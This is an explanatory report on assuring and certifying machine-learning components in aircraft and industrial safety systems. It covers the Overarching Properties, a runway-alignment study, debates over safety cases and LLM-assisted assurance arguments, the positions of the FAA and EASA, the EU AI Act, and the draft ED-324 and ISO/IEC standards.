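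### Three properties in place of a long list

The Overarching Properties are an attempt to state what all aviation assurance objectives are for. A working group that the FAA brought together reduced them to three, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out. Each one corresponds to a different mistake in the stall program:

| Property | Meaning | Example of a violation |
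|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely capture what stakeholders, regulations and the safety assessment demand | The requirements leave out airspeed |
| Correctness | The product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions | The code uses an exclusive "or" |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect | A leftover maintenance flag can switch off the protection |

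The working group also tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed weaknesses in that approach, so the group published the properties without criteria. An applicant therefore has to propose and justify both its own objectives and the work to meet them, and the authority has to judge the argument.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* objected in 2021 that the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance and need refining first. Daw and Holloway reply that the properties' generality lets them fit new technologies, and cite more than a dozen case studies. The case studies are good evidence that engineers can write such arguments, though many are research exercises. In one, on a neural network that monitors the health of a backup battery, the argument did not fully establish intent or correctness because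 of doubts about whether the data were representative. That result counts in the method's favour, because a useful method must not be able to justify every system.

### The runway-alignment study

Paul, Prince and colleagues followed the battery study with FAA-sponsored work on a much more critical function. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway's centre line after touchdown. The paper assumes level A because a failure could be catastrophic with or without a pilot supervising.

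Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate input filter and neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between them. The flight management system combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot. Only the filters and networks need an argument based on the Overarching Properties, and the conventional parts can follow existing standards.

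The claims rest on premises that the team's earlier report explains, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023). These are the main ones:

| Property | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover every stakeholder constraint and are verifiable, the training data contain no malicious samples, and unusual inputs receive proper treatment |
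| Correctness | The developers used the intended training data, the test data represent operating conditions, and the component meets its requirements |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every way the component could cause unacceptable harm, and requirements deal with each one |

Innocuity was the hardest to argue. Because nobody can trace the parts of a network to requirements, Paul and colleagues argue by contradiction that if the engineers have found and dealt with every harmful behaviour, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. The logic is sound, but they accept that it is hard to prove every harmful behaviour has been found and dealt with in a real-world system.

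They also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong about an ordinary image and that the component may be unable to detect the error. The 2026 version therefore lets requirements on other equipment deal with such failures. In the example, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If each cycle takes a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s with its heading 3 degrees off moves about 3 metres sideways before the announcement. If a wet runway causes the same error in all three networks, their estimates agree and the system announces no failure. The example requirements also don't cover how an aircraft without a pilot is steered after the announcement.

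The study provides the structure of an argument, but the applicant must supply most of the evidence. It describes a publicly available network, trained on about 179,000 simulated images and tested on 26,000. All the images show the same runway from a right-wing camera on one type of aircraft, so they provide no direct evidence about the nose and left-wing cameras. The network's mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions.

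The example requirements would not support a claim of intent either. They require the aircraft's angle to the centre line but not its distance from it, and they set no limit on the error. A network could satisfy them while the aircraft rolled along the edge of the runway. These requirements are only illustrations in a research study, but they show that a careful argument structure does not by itself reveal a missing requirement.

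The argument still depends on several assumptions. Image processing before the filter must be identical in training, testing and flight, and the flight management system must meet its new requirement. Each of these needs its own verification. Paul and colleagues leave open how a filter can recognise an unusual image, how to test whether data are representative, and how to quantify a network's probability of failure. The same problems arise in learning assurance, so arranging the evidence differently does not remove the need to solve them.

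### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

People who have to argue that a system is safe may look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes this criticism of safety cases and argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

A 2006 accident gives the criticism some support. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the fire risk, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. But he also concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger, so the accident is stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases in general.

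A harder complaint to answer is that there is little evidence that assurance cases improve safety. Serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of projects with and without assurance cases. Arguments about neural networks in aircraft also lack the long service record that supports DO-178C.

Engineers can counter bias by recording doubts in the argument itself. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* describes eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list possible reasons to reject a claim, called defeaters, and then argue that they have dealt with each one. For the sign detector, a defeater might be that the recorded approaches include too few signs with glare. The developer could answer it by measuring the miss rate on those signs separately. Engineers may still miss some relevant doubts, and a team that forgot about glare when collecting data may forget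 it again when listing defeaters.

An independent reviewer is more likely to notice flaws in the certification argument, especially if the reviewer's task is to find a reason to reject the system. The reviewer also needs access to the raw data and the means to run new tests, because the applicant chose the evidence in the argument.

Engineers can also state how confident they are in each claim. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 60% confident that all ten are true. If it is unknown how the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The calculation shows how small doubts can add up in a long argument, but the 95% is usually a judgement, so the result should not be treated as a measured probability of safety.

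### Language models as authors and critics

Writing and checking these arguments takes a lot of work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites a safety case for air traffic control that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Some researchers therefore want to use language models to help with this work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), for example, uses a model to generate defeaters, which are doubts about an argument.

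In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA looked for scientific support for such proposals. Of the 14 works they found, seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal notation, with some overlap. Only eight described a study of whether the method was effective.

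Some of these studies tested models' knowledge of the notation, for example by asking whether a goal can have several sub-goals. The answers are in manuals on the internet, so a correct reply is weak evidence that the model can judge an argument. Other studies asked models to reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully identified more than half of those on the human list. But the examples in such studies were small academic ones, far simpler than a real aircraft project. They also came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the training data may have included the answers.

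Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown the tools to be effective, and that the tools might reduce safety or fail to save money. Engineers would have to supervise the language model, which is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knew how well they would do it. A fair test would also sometimes compare the model with a simpler aid instead of an unaided engineer. A checklist of common defeaters, for example, might help as much as a language model and would be much easier to check.

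Models have improved greatly since then, so the older results are a poor guide to what a current model can do. Claude Mythos 5's results in the experiment on known software bugs suggest that a current model could be a useful critic of an assurance case. But the researchers could confirm each bug by running the program, whereas an engineer usually has to judge whether a proposed defeater matters. If a model lists 200 plausible doubts, the engineer could miss the three important ones.

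If a model writes the argument, engineers may also miss flaws they would have found by writing it themselves. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, considers the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them. An engineer who has to explain why 15,000 recorded approaches represent real operation may discover that they do not, but may simply accept a fluent explanation from a model. Daw and Holloway want people to write the first arguments for a new technology by hand, and to automate only once applicants and authorities understand what makes an argument sufficient.

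## How authorities and standards committees accept learned components

Aviation authorities have not agreed on what evidence is enough for a learned component. Of the two largest, the FAA agrees on methods for individual projects and plans to write general guidance from what it learns, while EASA is writing the general framework first. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call the FAA's approach bottom-up and EASA's top-down.

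### A cruise-level adviser at DAL D

An airliner's most fuel-efficient altitude depends on its weight, the wind and the temperature. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilots, who decide whether to follow it. A conventional algorithm can calculate the altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network instead. A poor suggestion would normally waste some fuel, and the function is at DAL D. Collins chose this low-risk function as a trial so that both sides could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

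The FAA handles such cases through issue papers, in which it records a certification question that its existing guidance does not settle, and the answer it agrees with the applicant. Collins began by submitting a white paper that covered three subjects:

- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure and tools
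- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Equipment containing the network still needs its own approval, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report one.

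The case shows that the FAA's existing process can deal with a neural network, but it is a weaker precedent for harder functions. At level D, nobody had to trace the network's weights. Because the network replaces an algorithm, Collins could presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any combination of aircraft weight, wind and temperature. The developer of a sign detector has no such algorithm and must rely on people to label images.

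### What the FAA wants measured

The FAA met with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" models, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, and limits the first approvals to learned models. It also favours starting with low-criticality functions and with lower-risk operations, such as cargo flights and drones.

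In its meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. The questions on the right apply them to the cruise-level adviser:

| Characteristic | What it describes | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | How far is the advice from the altitudes in the data? |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | What does it advise if someone enters an impossible weight? |
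| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | How far off will it be on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | How good the output calculation is, as a statistical measure | How certain is it that the advice is within 500 feet? |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | How much does one degree of temperature matter? |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the data | Do the data include heavy aircraft in very cold air? |

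The FAA expects each applicant to turn these characteristics into requirements for its own system and to show that the deployed system meets them. For sensitivity, suppose the network's calculated altitude changes by 400 feet per degree, and the temperature reading fluctuates by up to one degree either way. If the adviser rounds to the nearest of a set of cruise levels 2,000 feet apart, the fluctuation can change the advice whenever the calculated altitude is within 400 feet of the midpoint between two levels. That is 40% of cases if the altitudes are evenly spread. At 40 feet per degree, it is 4%, so a limit on sensitivity would make the advice switch back and forth less often.

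The value of good measurements still depends on the data being correct. If the algorithm that produced the modelling data used the wrong engine performance, the network could match that data closely and still give bad advice on every flight.

### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies an AI system by how it shares work and authority with people. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA describes four levels, from 0 to 3. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or affecting a decision. These examples illustrate the other three:

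| AI level | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Warns pilots about a no-entry sign |
| 2 | Works with a person, and can act under human oversight | Brakes before the sign while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Steers an aircraft without a pilot along the runway |

The DAL still applies alongside the AI level. A level 1 system could cause a crash without controlling the aircraft, for example by showing pilots in cloud the wrong bank angle. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that safety impact is also a criterion for setting the assurance requirements, as it is for conventional systems.

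EASA also requires explainability for both engineers and pilots. Engineers need enough information to investigate the model's behaviour, such as a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the sign detector. Pilots need to understand an output well enough to use it, so they might see the camera image with a box around the sign. Neither the heat map nor the box proves that the detector is right. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects further safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

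The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, the second condition would exclude almost any network that reads camera images. That seems too strict for a warning that pilots can check by looking out of the window, but the association has a stronger case where pilots would have no time to check.

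On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but EASA had not published it by September.

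EASA's concept papers are guidance issued ahead of the rules. The proposed issue of June 2026 extends them to level 3, including operations with the human user remotely present or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, which needs different evidence. A controller that learns by trial and error in a simulator has no set of correct answers to compare its outputs with, so the FAA's measure of precision has no obvious meaning for it. The developer would instead have to justify the simulator and the reward, which is the score that training is designed to maximise.

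EASA initially excludes level A and B items at every AI level, which rules out both the learned elevator controller and the runway-alignment system. At first, it will also accept only models trained offline by supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). A developer who retrains an approved model must control and document the change. A developer who moves the same model to another processor must analyse which assurance objectives need to be met again.

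### Whether Europe has certified a learned system

EASA can approve a system before the new rules are in place. It sets special conditions for the project and records the agreed method in a certification review item, which serves much the same purpose as an FAA issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

There is little sign that any approvals followed. EASA's September 2026 paper reviews its AI work for other aviation authorities and names no approved system. One candidate was a traffic detector, expected in 2026, that finds other aircraft in camera images. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes visual traffic detection among its use cases but gives no certification status. Neither document is a register of certificates, so an approval could be missing from both. But EASA would have had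 good reason to tell other authorities about its first approval, so it probably had none to report by September.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no level 2 approvals before 2035. The date deserves caution because the remark is second-hand and fits poorly with EASA's decision to publish guidance for level 2 applicants in 2024.

### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

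The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Its Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that aviation rules on AI safety components must take these requirements into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. Aircraft makers will follow the resulting aviation rules and do not have to apply most of the Act directly.

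The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, keeps this arrangement and clarifies what counts as a safety component. An AI system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The cruise-level adviser might therefore fall outside the high-risk category, since its purpose is to save fuel, but the sign detector would not, because its purpose is to prevent an accident.

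The regulation also postponed the Act's main deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as some in employment and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I |

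Aviation is in a part of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The last date is therefore a poor guide to when an aircraft maker must comply. That depends on EASA's own rules, which were unfinished in September 2026.

### ED-324/ARP6983, between system and software standards

The joint committee that identified the problem in 2021 has been writing a standard to address it, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. Authorities hope to use it much like DO-178C, as a single method accepted on both sides of the Atlantic.

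ED-324 adds a layer for machine-learning constituents between the existing system and item standards. The system standard, ARP4754B, governs how engineers divide an aircraft function among its parts and assign their assurance levels. The item standards are DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. ED-324 covers the machine-learning constituent from its requirements and data through training to verification of the model. Engineers then implement the model under the item standards, which stay unchanged.

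A constituent may be part of a larger program, or it may contain several items, such as image-processing software on one processor and a network on a separate accelerator. If it contains several items, testing each one separately cannot show that the installed model still performs as it did after training, so the developer has to check this on the integrated system.

The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It is limited to models trained by supervised learning and fixed in service, and it excludes information security and human factors. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a developer cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level higher than DAL C. The working group, which includes regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

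Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE (2024) expected the committee to finish the process document in 2025, and an older version of the EUROCAE working-group page gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot to deal with and was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's November news items included another new document but nothing on ED-324, so the standard was very probably still unpublished in early December.

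The delay is one of EASA's main reservations, because EASA wants to use the standard in the rules that the AI Act requires. It also insists that the standard continue to cover aircraft and air traffic management, as well as whole constituents and the models inside them. It wants the content to reflect a wide range of industry practice, drawn from several use cases and current certification projects. The FAA objects to the method itself.

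### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers produce a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. Two teams could follow the same process and have records that look equally good, but one team's sign detector might miss 8% of images and the other's 12%. They would have to measure the detectors' performance to find this difference.

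SAE and EUROCAE defend process objectives as a way to limit development errors and unintended behaviour, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. They also describe their approach as performance-based, because the system's requirements set thresholds that the model must meet. Both sides therefore want evidence of process and of performance, but they disagree about which should count most.

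The FAA has a good argument at levels C and D, where enough test rigs could measure the failure rate directly. Test rigs could not do this at level A, so if an authority ever accepts a learned component at that level, it will have to rely on something other than direct measurement.

But measurements also need process evidence. A test score alone doesn't show whether the developer tried many versions on the same images and picked the best. To check, an authority would need either test images the developer has never seen or the development records, which the six characteristics cannot replace.

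Bezzecchi and colleagues, presenting the industry's view, say that the FAA and EASA most need to agree on one process. They recommend finishing ED-324 and having both authorities endorse it. Until then, they want the two authorities to run joint pilot projects, publish clearer guidance on common uses, and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. They warn that paying for two separate certification efforts could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft.

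They also advise manufacturers to build modular learned components that can meet the stricter authority's demands on each point. A supplier would keep detailed records of its data and training for EASA and report the six characteristics for the FAA. Many of the same tests could serve both authorities, since EASA also asks for performance, generalisation and robustness results. The duplicated cost may therefore come more from negotiating two methods of compliance than from testing, and a common standard would help most with the negotiation.

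### Classes and usage levels outside aviation

Industrial safety has no close equivalent of the FAA's issue papers, so developers and assessors depend more on standards committees. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI in two ways. Its usage level describes the role that AI plays:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A network stops a robot when it detects a person |
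| A2 | Runs in the safety system but cannot make such decisions | A network looks for signs of a failing sensor |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model writes code for a protective stop |
| B2 | Helps develop a function that cannot | A language model writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner causes more protective stops |
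| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network counts parts on an isolated computer |

The technology class describes how well the available methods can assure the AI. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III.

The warehouse robot's depth-sensing network, for example, is in Class II. If the robot stops for an obstacle only when the network reports one, the usage level is A1, and the developer needs the additional methods for a component on which people's safety directly depends. If a certified scanner stops the robot and the network only chooses the route, the usage level is C. The class is the same in both cases because the network is equally hard to analyse. The usage level would drop to D, where the AI has no special functional safety requirements, only if strict separation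 prevented the network from affecting the safety function at all.

The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. A three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, along with guidance and worked examples. The ISO/IEC committee on AI is developing it jointly with the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508, and it was still in draft in 2025. This arrangement suggests that the third edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027, will leave detailed requirements for machine learning to the separate specification, even if it changes the old table row on AI.

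European standards also do not yet specify the additional evidence needed for a learned safety function. Machinery manufacturers may for now use standards written for the AI Act, but European standards bodies missed deadlines for these in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management for AI providers, which does not set criteria for whether a network detects people reliably enough. An assessor therefore still has to agree the additional evidence with the developer for each product, much as the FAA did with Collins.
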